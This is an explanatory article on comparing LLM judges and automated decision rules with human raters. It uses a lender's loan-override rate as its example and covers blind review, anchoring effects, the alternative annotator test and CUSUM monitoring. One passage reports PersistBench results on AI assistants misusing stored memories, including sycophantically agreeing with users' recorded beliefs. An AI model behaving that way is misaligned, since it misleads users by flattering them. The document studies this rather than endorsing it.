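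A perfect score may be impossible because people's preferences can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any single ranking can match at most two of those choices. LLM judges that compare two outputs can be inconsistent too, and may change their answer when the order of the outputs is reversed.

### From single cases to rankings of systems

Evaluators often rank systems by adding up verdicts on many cases from each system. People may disagree about a large share of the cases and still arrive at nearly the same ranking.

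The best-known evidence comes from search engines. In the TREC workshops, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors read retrieved documents and mark those relevant to a topic. Lesk and Salton found in 1968 that the ranking of systems remained stable when assessors disagreed. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested this on TREC's much larger collections. For 48 topics, Voorhees had judgments from one primary and two secondary assessors, from a group that NIST says had 14 people. She ranked the systems using different combinations of these judgments and compared the rankings.

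The primary assessor and a secondary assessor agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that either of them considered relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) argues that these figures are too high because the sample contained too many documents that the primary assessor had marked relevant, and estimates about 30% and 35% for the full set. Yet NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings of systems, so only about 3% of pairs of systems changed places.

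For example, suppose a judge gets each yes-or-no verdict wrong 20% of the time, at random. A system with 70% acceptable outputs will score about 62%, and one with 60% will score about 56%. The gap is smaller, but the better system still comes first. With 100 outputs from each system, the order would reverse about one time in five, but with 1,000 it would reverse less than 1% of the time. More data won't correct the order if the errors favour the weaker system. If the judge accepts an extra 10% of that system's outputs because of their style, it will score 66% and rank first.

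Voorhees argues in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that differences between assessors matter only if they change how systems compare. That is reasonable for choosing between search engines, and it could help a lender that uses its approvers' verdicts to choose between two scorecards. But it doesn't apply to decisions about individuals, because an applicant whom one officer rejects and another would have approved isn't helped when such differences cancel out over thousands of files.

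### Does the finding hold for newer systems?

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a 2019 TREC collection that researchers still use heavily. Eight retrieval academics judged 43 topics on a four-grade scale, two to a topic. They often understood the queries differently. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one pictured a patient's sibling and another a reader with medical knowledge.

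Kappa between the original and new judgments was only 0.11 to 0.19 on the four-grade scale, and about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. Even so, rankings of systems based on the new judgments had an average tau of 0.88 with the original ranking, a Spearman correlation of 0.97 and an RBO of 0.89.

The averages don't show that, among the newest systems, those that used LLMs or had learned from LLM output changed rank more than the others, and often fell. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems, and found that the best systems came close to the annotators' score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left little room to show that one top system was better than another.

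LLM judges now do some of the assessors' work. According to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), studies typically report a tau above 0.85 between system rankings based on LLM labels and those based on human labels. The paper suggests a minimum of 0.9 because Voorhees found almost exactly that tau between rankings based on two groups of people's labels on another TREC collection, where kappa was 0.52. It also notes that LLMs often give higher grades than people do. If an LLM judge raises every system's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, just as recalibration leaves the order of cases unchanged.

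A high tau can come mostly from easy comparisons. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a result in which tau was 0.89 across 75 systems. Without the 15 weakest, tau fell to 0.84, so about 8% of pairs were in the opposite order. One system scored 0.81 with the LLM's labels but 0.63 with human ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment in which tau was about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means roughly a quarter of pairs were reversed. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found clearly lower agreement with tau-AP and RBO, and concluded that LLM labels fail to identify the best systems.

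That conclusion may be too strong. The best systems tend to have similar scores, so a second group of people might also put many of them in a different order. A fair test would also measure how closely people agree on the order of the same systems. In the question-answering study that supplied the definition of tau, an automated grader that long predates today's LLMs reached a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking of 41 entries, while a single human judge averaged 0.956.

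Even a very poor judge can produce a ranking that correlates moderately with the human one. Soboroff and colleagues (2001) got this result with random relevance labels, in an experiment described in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*. But *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains that automatic methods can make the best systems look like the worst, because the best and worst systems both retrieve documents that other systems don't find. A moderate tau is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise the best items.

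The result may also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested LLM judges on searches in Brazilian Portuguese, produced a complete set of labels for each combination of model and prompt. Calculating tau separately for each set shows whether the ranking changes with the prompt.

### A human check on eight models

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with people on both single cases and rankings. The judge grades responses in a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants misuse stored memories about a user, either by bringing them into unrelated conversations ("leakage") or by agreeing too readily with the user's recorded beliefs ("sycophancy").

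Agreement on single responses was only moderate. One annotator graded 52 responses for leakage and 50 for sycophancy. The judge gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as the annotator on 79% of the leakage responses and 78% of the sycophancy responses, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.54.

To check the rankings, six annotators gave 150 ratings covering eight AI models. The researchers converted these ratings into a score for each AI model using a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from paired comparisons. The correlation between these scores and the judge's failure rates was −0.896 for leakage and −0.884 for sycophancy. Both correlations are negative because the models people preferred failed less often.

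Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the standard formula, the 95% interval for leakage runs from about −0.52 to −0.98, and that ignores the uncertainty in the human scores. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the 150 ratings averaged at most about five per pair. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that these are too few to estimate the gaps between models reliably, though they consider the rankings good enough to support the automated measure.

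The models were also easy to tell apart. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the leakage tests and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking failed 91%, so even a judge that makes many mistakes could rank them correctly. Closer comparisons are much harder. In the full benchmark of 18 models, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B both had a leakage failure rate of 59.5%, and Llama-4-Maverick had 59.0%. The human check is not good evidence that Llama-4-Maverick is better than the other two.

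## Setting a fair human baseline

The human baseline for judging the lender's 90 overrides is the rate at which two approvers disagree about the same files. The lender can't calculate this rate from its monthly records, because only one approver decided each file, and that approver had usually seen the score. A fair baseline needs at least two people to judge each case without seeing the score, the rank or one another's decisions.

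### Seeing the recommendation first

People who see a recommendation tend to move towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from group conversations about health and vaccination in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw themes GPT-4 had suggested, while a control group worked unaided.

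In the control group, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. In the groups that saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. One of those groups knew that the suggestions came from an AI system. Seeing the suggestions could greatly change how often workers chose a particular theme. The control group applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19.

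GPT-4 looked far more accurate when the researchers tested it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

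The workers seem to have kept reading the excerpts. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group, and they spent longer on each excerpt, though they also had an extra question to answer. The experiment also doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, since the themes are open to interpretation and some suggestions may have reminded people of a theme they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. But even good suggestions make the labels less useful as a baseline, because people who have adopted a model's answer no longer provide an independent check on it.

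The same thing could easily happen at the lender. Suppose its approvers would disagree with the rule on 150 of 1,000 files without seeing the score, but give way on 60 of those once they see it. The records would show 90 overrides, just as they would if the approvers had truly agreed with the rule on the other 910 files. Disagreement between approvers would shrink too, because they would all be giving way to the same score. In the experiment, the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that all five workers chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance.

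### Noticing an error without acting on it

Experts can recognise a bad recommendation and still leave their own rating unchanged. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos blind. They then saw an LLM judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. They warned the experts that the judge could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

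The experts were fairly good at telling planted errors from correct scores. They gave a planted error a lower agreement rating than a correct score 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77). They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, compared with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points out, but only 29% of those that were two points out. Yet they revised their own scores almost as often when they saw a correct score (17% of the time) as when they saw a planted error (21%).

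This is less worrying than it sounds because the experts had already recorded their own scores, so someone who spotted a planted error usually had no reason to change anything. Of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score and away from the reference score, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. Recording a blind judgment first seems to have protected the experts from most of the planted errors, although the study had no comparison group that saw the judge's scores from the start.

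In a loan office, the rule's recommendation stands unless the approver overrides it, which may require a written reason or a supervisor's approval. The override count therefore excludes cases where an approver has doubts but lets the recommendation stand. The lender could record some of these doubts by asking approvers to rate their agreement with each recommendation separately from the decision.

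The experts' second-round scores would also have made a poor baseline. Krippendorff's alpha among them rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the judge's scores. They may have become more accurate as well, since their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, no control group scored the videos twice without seeing the judge's scores, and the reference scores came from a single researcher who had read the judge's comments. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the blind ratings, the improvement was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10 points.

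A lender can also plant errors. It could take closed files on which several experienced officers independently reached the same decision, attach the opposite recommendation, and count how many its approvers overturn. If they overturn 22 of 50, the catch rate is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 58%. The test should also include files with correct recommendations, since an approver who overturned everything would catch every planted error. The catch rate will probably still be too optimistic, because files on which officers agree tend to be clear-cut, which makes the errors easier to spot. EduPanel likewise left out errors that experts could not verify from the video.

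### Drawing a blind sample

For a blind review, the lender has to remove the score, the rank, the recommendation and any earlier decision from each file. It should also remove indirect clues, such as a queue label of "borderline", which would let the approver guess roughly what the score was. Mixing the blind files into ordinary work helps keep approvers from taking unusual care over them.

One simple design is to hide the score on a random half of the files. If approvers disagree with the rule on 15% of the files without scores and 9% of those with them, the difference of 6 percentage points estimates how much seeing the score reduces disagreement. Approvers may be right to defer to the score, because it may reflect information they overlooked. Planted errors can show whether they also defer to recommendations that are plainly wrong.

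The sample must also represent all the cases, which is harder when approvers review some kinds of case more often than others. Suppose approvers review all 200 of the lender's recommended approvals but only 80 of its 800 recommended rejections, chosen at random. They overturn 50 of the approvals and 4 of the rejections. The raw override rate is 54 out of 280, or 19%, about twice the 9% in the original example.

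The usual correction weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of review. Recommended approvals were always reviewed, so each has a weight of 1. Recommended rejections had a 10% chance of review, so each reviewed one has a weight of 10. The 4 low-side overrides therefore count as 40, and the override rate is (50 + 40) / 1,000, which is again 9%.

| | Reviewed | Overturned | Weight | Estimated overrides |
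|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended approvals | 200 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Recommended rejections | 80 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 280 | 54 | | 90 |

The high-side and low-side rates are still 25% and 5%. They need no weights here, because each describes only one group and the lender sampled at random within it. Kappa does need weights, and without them it would be 0.60 rather than 0.71.

Weighting removes the bias but can't make up for the small sample. With 4 overrides in 80 files, the 95% interval for the low-side rate runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%, so the overall override rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15%. Large weights make this worse. Suppose 100 of the 800 recommended rejections are just below the cut-off, and the lender reviews 50 of these and 35 of the other 700, giving weights of 2 and 20. If approvers overturn 10 files near the cut-off and 1 further down, the estimate is again 40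 low-side overrides, but 20 of those come from a single file.

Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of review, such as the 450 job applicants whom the screening tool removed before the hiring manager looked. It also fails if approvers pick the files themselves or review only those where the applicant complained. Applicants probably complain most about the rule's worst decisions, so multiplying the overrides in those files by ten would give far too high a figure.

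### How often approvers disagree with one another

To measure the human baseline, the lender gives the same files to several approvers, who judge them independently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors called this a noise audit. The lender doesn't need to know the right answers, because it is measuring only how much the decision depends on who makes it.

Suppose that five officers each review the same 100 files blind. They all agree on 70 files, one officer dissents on 20, and they split three to two on the other 10. Five officers form ten pairs. A single dissenter disagrees with four colleagues, so four pairs disagree, while a three-to-two split puts six pairs in disagreement. The baseline is the average across all files:

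(70 × 0 + 20 × 4/10 + 10 × 6/10) / 100 = 14%

The lender then compares the rule with each officer on the same files. If the rule disagrees with them 17% of the time on average, it disagrees with an officer slightly more often than another officer would. With only 100 files, a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Because both rates come from the same files, the lender should repeatedly resample those files to calculate a confidence interval for the gap itself.

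The month's 9% override rate comes from approvers who had seen the score, while the 14% comes from officers who had not. The lower override rate is therefore not evidence that approvers agree with the rule more than with each other.

Even a rule that matches the baseline exactly may make plenty of mistakes. Suppose that each approver is wrong about 5% of cases, and that their mistakes are independent. Two approvers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. A flawless rule would disagree with an approver only when the approver was wrong, in 5% of cases. If the rule is wrong about a share r of cases, also independently, the rate is:

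disagreement with an approver = 0.05 × (1 − r) + 0.95 × r = 0.05 + 0.9r

This is 9.5% when r is 5%. Under these assumptions, a rule that disagrees with approvers as often as they disagree with each other is wrong as often as they are.

The assumption of independent mistakes matters because approvers who had the same training may misjudge the same applicants. Suppose they are all wrong about the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they distrust a sound type of income, and each is independently wrong about 5% of the rest.

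| Comparison | Independent mistakes only | With a shared mistake on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvers | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| An approver and a flawless rule | 5% | 14.5% |
| An approver and a rule that makes only the shared mistake | Not applicable | 4.5% |

The flawless rule now disagrees with approvers far more than they disagree with each other. The rule that copied their shared mistake seems to do best, although it is wrong in about a tenth of cases. Blind review doesn't solve this problem, and repayment records may not either, because they leave out rejected applicants.

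Experts sometimes make the same mistake. In the EduPanel study, the narrator of a video on cell division put DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the blind round, although one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The LLM judge detected the mistake, but its lower score for the video would have counted against it in a comparison with the human baseline.

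### One colleague or the average of many

The baseline also has to measure agreement the same way for judges and people. A common error is to measure how well a judge agrees with the average of many people, then compare that with how well two individuals agree. An average is easier to match because much of the variation between individuals cancels out.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) compares an LLM judge's agreement with managers to the managers' agreement with each other. Sixteen practising managers and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same AI-generated answers to ten business problems on four criteria, from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, while pairs of managers had an average correlation of 0.158. The paper concludes that the judge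 follows the experts' collective opinion more consistently than one expert follows another.

A fair comparison would ask how well one manager matches the average of the other 15. If every pair of people has the same correlation r, one person's correlation with the average of n others is:

√n × r / √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.158 and n = 15, this is 0.612 / 1.792, or about 0.34. The judge's 0.715 belongs beside 0.34, which makes its lead much smaller. The formula also works in reverse. A correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 managers implies about 0.33 with a typical individual, to set beside 0.158. Either way, the judge does about twice as well as a manager, where the published comparison suggests more than four times. (The formula strictly applies to Pearson correlations, so these figures are approximate.)

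The judge therefore still comes out ahead, but there are other reasons for caution. The 40 pairs of ratings come from only ten answers. The managers gave most answers close to full marks, which leaves little variation and can make the correlation between managers look low. Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a rater is. When rating whether answers met the stated constraints, the judge had a correlation of 0.90 with the managers' average, but its average rating was 3.20 and theirs was 4.66. If a company approved only answers rated 4 or higher, it would probably reject many more using the judge's ratings than using the managers'.

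The reverse problem arises when researchers compare each person with an average that includes that person's own rating. The EduPanel judge was on average 0.85 points away from a consensus of the blind ratings, while the median expert was 0.87 away. The experts had a slight advantage, as the paper acknowledges, because their own ratings helped form the consensus. Comparing each expert with a consensus of the other 11 would remove this advantage.

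### Inside the human range

Researchers often report that an automated judge's agreement with people falls within the range of agreement between people. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) reports this for a system that revises clinical trials' eligibility rules. The judge, GPT-4o, scored from 0 to 4 how closely each revision matched the one the trial's organisers had made. Ten experts rated 160 cases, giving 200 ratings to compare with the judge's.

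On the graded scale, quadratically weighted kappa between experts ranged from 0.531 to 0.823. Kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.694, within that range. But on the yes-or-no question of whether a revision was acceptable, kappa was only 0.292 and varied about three times as much.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl treat the graded result as the main one, arguing correctly that a yes-or-no answer discards information about partial agreement. But the two statistics also measure different things, since quadratic weights give substantial credit for near misses and a yes-or-no kappa gives none. The paper doesn't report the range of agreement between experts on the yes-or-no question, so a reader can't tell whether the judge did badly or the experts disagreed just as much among themselves.

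The judge's threshold for "acceptable" may be part of the explanation. The judge gave 75% of GPT-4o's revisions a score of 3 or 4, where 3 means largely equivalent to the real revision, but labeled only 20% acceptable. If the experts accepted revisions they scored 3, they would often have disagreed with the judge's verdict while giving a similar score. The choice of measure also affects which system looks better. Llama-3.1-70B had a smaller share of revisions scoring at least 3 (62%) than GPT-4o, but a larger share that the judge labeled acceptable (38%). A lender that has to approve or reject each applicant should care more about agreement on the verdict than on the score.

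Falling within the human range is also an easy standard to meet, because a judge only has to do better than the pair of people who agree least. One careless expert can lower the bottom of the range and make the test easier to pass. Comparing the judge with the average pair, with a confidence interval for the difference, would be more informative. RECITE has 200 ratings of 160 cases, so there is little overlap between experts for calculating that interval.

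### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal way to decide whether an LLM can take the place of a human annotator. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases. A lender could put its ranking rule in the LLM's place. For yes-or-no decisions, the test works like this:

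1. The approvers and the rule each decide every case independently.
2. The lender sets one approver aside. For each case, it calculates the share of the remaining approvers who agree with the rule, and the share who agree with the approver it set aside.
3. It counts how often the rule does at least as well as that approver, and how often the approver does at least as well as the rule. Ties count for both.
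4. It tests whether the rule's rate is higher than the approver's rate minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human work, and the paper uses 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. It repeats this for every approver, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The rule passes if it beats at least half of the approvers.

Suppose the lender sets officer A aside and compares A with the rule on 100 files. They tie on 80, the rule is closer to the other officers on 8, and A is closer on 12. The rule therefore does at least as well as A on 88% of files, and A does at least as well as the rule on 92%. A is ahead by 4 percentage points, but the allowance for experts is 20 points. The test statistic is (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.045, or about −3.6, so the rule clearly beats A. With an allowance of 10 points, the statistic would be about −1.3, and the rule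 would not beat A.

The allowance therefore matters as much as the data. Calderon and colleagues reason that because experts cost more, replacing them is worthwhile even if some quality is lost. That makes sense for labelling research data, but it is harder to justify for loan decisions, where applicants are harmed by a worse decision while the lender keeps the savings.

When approvals are rare, the basic test can be far too easy to pass. Suppose three officers agree on all 100 files and approve 10. A rule that rejects everyone ties with each officer on 90 files and does worse on 10, so it trails by only 10 percentage points. That is well within the expert allowance, and the rule passes with a test statistic of about −3.3. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for imbalanced labels, and a lender that rejects most applicants should use it or test approvals and rejections separately.

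The test also treats the majority view as the standard. The paper proves that, for yes-or-no and other categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. The test can therefore show that a rule is an adequate substitute for one more approver, but the rule can't earn a higher score by accounting for something that all the approvers missed.

When the researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six LLMs, at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, but the uneven results within tasks are still instructive. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. A lender could likewise find that its rule substitutes well for an officer on salaried applicants but poorly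 on the self-employed.

Asking the same people to review every test case is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they studied did not have the same reviewers for every case. Their version of the test needs at least three human labels per case, but the people who supply them can differ from case to case. The test draws three labels for each case and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per case with the LLM's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the cases. The LLM passes if disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, rises by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the resamples.

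If alpha among the people is 0.60, the test allows it to fall to 0.56 when one label is replaced. If alpha starts at 0.20, it may fall to 0.12. The test is more lenient when people agree less, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it when alpha is below 0.2. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when the researchers used the best prompt for each combination. The second figure is somewhat inflated because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

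An LLM can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of the people it would replace. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when the groups' views matter. For a lender, that could mean separate tests for branch officers and head-office staff, if the two tend to see different aspects of an application.

### Cases with more than one defensible answer

All these comparisons assume that each person gives one answer and that different answers are disagreements, but sometimes two answers are both reasonable. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because its rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Clearer instructions could settle this case, once someone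 with authority decides what the chatbot is for.

Other cases have more than one acceptable answer even with good instructions. A lender's policy may tell officers to weigh a short trading history against strong savings without saying how much each should count. An officer who approves such an applicant may think a rejection would also be acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), who study how to validate LLM judges, call this rating indeterminacy. If the form allows only one answer, the record doesn't show that the officer found both acceptable.

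The remedy is to let approvers mark every decision they consider defensible. The lender can then separate real conflicts, in which an approver considers the other decision indefensible, from cases where two approvers chose different defensible decisions.

Having officers mark every defensible decision can considerably change how the rule compares with a human colleague. Suppose that two officers review 100 files blind and differ on 14, while the rule differs from the first officer on 15. The rule agrees with her about as often as her colleague does. But when she marks every decision she finds defensible, she accepts 9 of her colleague's 14 differing decisions and only 4 of the rule's 15.

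| | Different first choices | Differences she accepts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer and colleague | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| First officer and rule | 15 | 4 | 11 |

The rule is in real conflict with her on 11 files, more than twice as many as her colleague does. The comparison could also favor the rule, since a rule that seems to disagree with approvers unusually often may just be choosing the other defensible answer. Collecting the extra answers takes more time, and cautious approvers may mark both decisions as defensible on every difficult file to avoid committing themselves. The extra work is probably worthwhile mainly for files near the cut-off, where both decisions are most likely to seem defensible.

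## Deciding when disagreement is sustained

Suppose the lender's override rate is usually 9% but rises to 10.8% in the latest month. The approvers may have begun to disagree with the rule more often, or that month's applications may have been unusual. One month's figure isn't enough to tell which, because the number of overrides in 1,000 applications varies by chance even when neither the rule nor the approvers have changed.

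### A control chart for the override rate

A control chart plots the monthly disagreement rate against limits that show how far chance would normally move it. With a 9% baseline and 1,000 cases a month, the standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the baseline, which gives 6.3% and 11.7%. The month at 10.8% is within these limits. If the true rate stayed at 9%, the monthly rate would exceed the upper limit about once in 50 years.

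The limit that keeps false alarms rare also makes the chart slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rises to 10.5%, a typical month has 105 overrides, but it takes 118 to cross the limit. That happens in about one month in ten, so the lender would wait ten months on average for a signal. In that time, its approvers would make about 150 more overrides than they would have at the old rate.

Many organisations don't use limits. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, cite a review of 1,488 charts used by the boards of 30 English hospitals. Only 6% of the charts had limits to show the role of chance.

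### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting changes sooner because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. The lender keeps a running total, which starts at zero:

new total = max(0, old total + this month's overrides − 97)

The 97 is the expected 90 overrides plus an allowance of 7, about half of the 15-override rise that the lender wants to detect. The allowance lowers the total in an ordinary month, but the total never falls below zero, so earlier quiet months can't offset a new rise in overrides. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that an allowance of half the target rise gives the shortest average delay in detecting a rise of that size, among all charts with the same frequency of false alarms.

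The lender investigates when the total exceeds a threshold, say 27. In this example, the true rate rises to 10.5% at the start of month 3:

| Month | Overrides | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 0 |
| 2 | 86 | 0 |
| 3 | 106 | 9 |
| 4 | 99 | 11 |
| 5 | 110 | 24 |
| 6 | 104 | 31 (alarm) |

No month came near the control chart's limit of 117. The running total was last at zero in month 2, so the best estimate, though a rough one, is that the rise began in month 3.

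To choose the threshold, the lender needs to know how often it would cause false alarms and how long it would take to detect a real rise. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both:

average months to an alarm ≈ (exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

Here k is the allowance and h the threshold, both in standard errors. One standard error is about 9 overrides, so k is 0.75 and h is 3. The formula gives about 450 months between false alarms, and tables from the software company SAS give 443, or 37 years. To find the delay, subtract the size of the rise from k. A rise of 15 overrides is 1.66 standard errors, so k becomes −0.91 and the average delay is about four months. (These figures treat monthly counts as normally distributed, which is close but not exact.)

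| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a rise to 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.5 years | 2.3 months |
| 20 | 12 years | 3.2 months |
| 27 | 37 years | 4.0 months |
| 34 | 115 years | 4.8 months |

Each step up the table of thresholds adds less than a month of delay but cuts false alarms to about a third. A threshold of 14 would be reasonable if an alarm only means that someone reads 20 files, but 27 is better if it means an expensive outside review.

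The average time to a false alarm can mislead, because false alarms don't arrive at regular intervals. As Neuburger and colleagues point out, more than half come sooner than the average. With a threshold of 27, the lender still has about a one-in-eight chance of a false alarm in the first five years.

The CUSUM also did better in their comparison of charts on medical data. They set the charts to give a false alarm about once every 10,000 patients, then calculated how quickly each would detect a change. A rise from 10% to 15% took 330 patients to detect with a CUSUM and 400 with a control chart that also used persistence rules. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the figures were 70 and 200. The CUSUM was faster partly because it updated after every patient, while the control chart had to wait for a batch to fill. The lender could likewise update its total after each file.

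The CUSUM's main drawback is that a manager will find a total of 31 much harder to interpret than an override rate of 10.4%. Plotting the override rate on a control chart alongside the CUSUM solves this, and the control chart will also catch a sudden large jump.

### Three months running

Managers often prefer a persistence rule, such as "investigate if disagreement is high three months running". How well this works depends almost entirely on the threshold for "high".

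| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a rise to 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Three months running above 9% | 16 months | 3.5 months |
| Three months running above 9.9% | 31 years | 6 months |
| Eight months running above 9% | 64 years | 11 months |
| Three months running above 11.7% | Practically never | 92 years |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 27 | 37 years | 4 months |

Three months above the baseline is weak evidence, because nearly half of all months are above it by chance. Requiring three months above the control limit makes the rule useless for detecting small rises, because each month has only a one-in-ten chance of crossing that limit. A line one standard error above the baseline, at 9.9%, is a sensible compromise. It takes about two months longer than the CUSUM to detect a rise, but the delay may be acceptable for a rule that everyone can apply without a formula.

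Using several rules together produces more false alarms than using any one of them alone. With normally distributed data, limits set three standard errors on either side of the baseline produce a false alarm about once in 370 points. Adding the other three Western Electric rules, a standard set of persistence rules from manufacturing, raises the rate to about once in 92.

### Variation that the formula leaves out

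All these calculations assume that the lender knows its baseline and that only chance moves the rate from month to month, and neither assumption is quite true.

A baseline from a single month is far too uncertain, with a 95% interval from 7.2% to 10.8%. A year of 12,000 cases narrows the interval to between 8.5% and 9.5%, but an error within that range can still make false alarms much more frequent. If the true rate is 9.3% and the lender uses 9%, the CUSUM will give a false alarm about every seven years instead of every 37.

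Changes in the mix of applicants can also look like changes in disagreement. Suppose the rule recommends 300 approvals one month instead of 200. Approvers still overturn 25% of recommended approvals and 5% of recommended rejections, which now makes 75 + 35 = 110 overrides. After three such months the running total would be 39, well past the threshold, though nobody has changed how they judge applications. Charting the high-side and low-side rates separately avoids this. The lender could also recalculate the expected number of overrides each month from the cases it received. Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001), in *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, developed a similar CUSUM for monitoring surgeons' patient death rates, which adjusts for how ill the patients are.

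Because approvers differ in strictness, a change in the rota can change the override rate even if each approver is as strict as before. In the earlier example of five approvers, one overturned 55% of recommended approvals and another only 10%. If the stricter one covers the other's 40 files for a month, the lender should expect 18 more high-side overrides. That would raise the high-side rate from 25% to 34%, at its upper control limit.

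The best protection against false alarms is to measure how much the rate has varied in the past. Suppose that over two stable years the monthly count had a standard deviation of 13 overrides, instead of the 9 that the formula predicts. The upper control limit should then be about 12.9%, since the old limit would give a false alarm about every five years. A CUSUM with the old settings would give one about every four years. Raising its threshold to about 52 restores the original 37 years between false alarms, but the average time to detect a rise to 10.5% grows from four months to about seven.

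A high month may also be more likely after another high month, perhaps because a difficult loan campaign lasts for a quarter. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each month from the previous ones and chart only the prediction errors.

### Watching many segments

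A lender that checks 20 branches separately will get more false alarms than one that checks only the total. If each branch has its own CUSUM with a false alarm every 37 years, the lender as a whole will have one about every 22 months. Raising each threshold from 3 to about 5 standard errors brings the lender's overall rate back to one every 37 years, but sustained disagreement then takes longer to detect.

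Changes are even harder to spot in small segments. A branch with 50 applications a month has an upper control limit of about 21%, so a rise from 9% to 10.5% would be very hard to detect. It makes more sense to chart the total and a few large groups chosen in advance, such as self-employed applicants, and look at smaller segments only after an alarm. If one of 20 segments then stands out, the next month's files are a better test of the difference than the files in which it was found.

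### Tests for continual checking

Ordinary significance tests produce too many false alarms when people keep repeating them. If the lender runs a test at the 5% level every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand. They are therefore not valid for someone who watches a dashboard and acts when the figures look bad enough.

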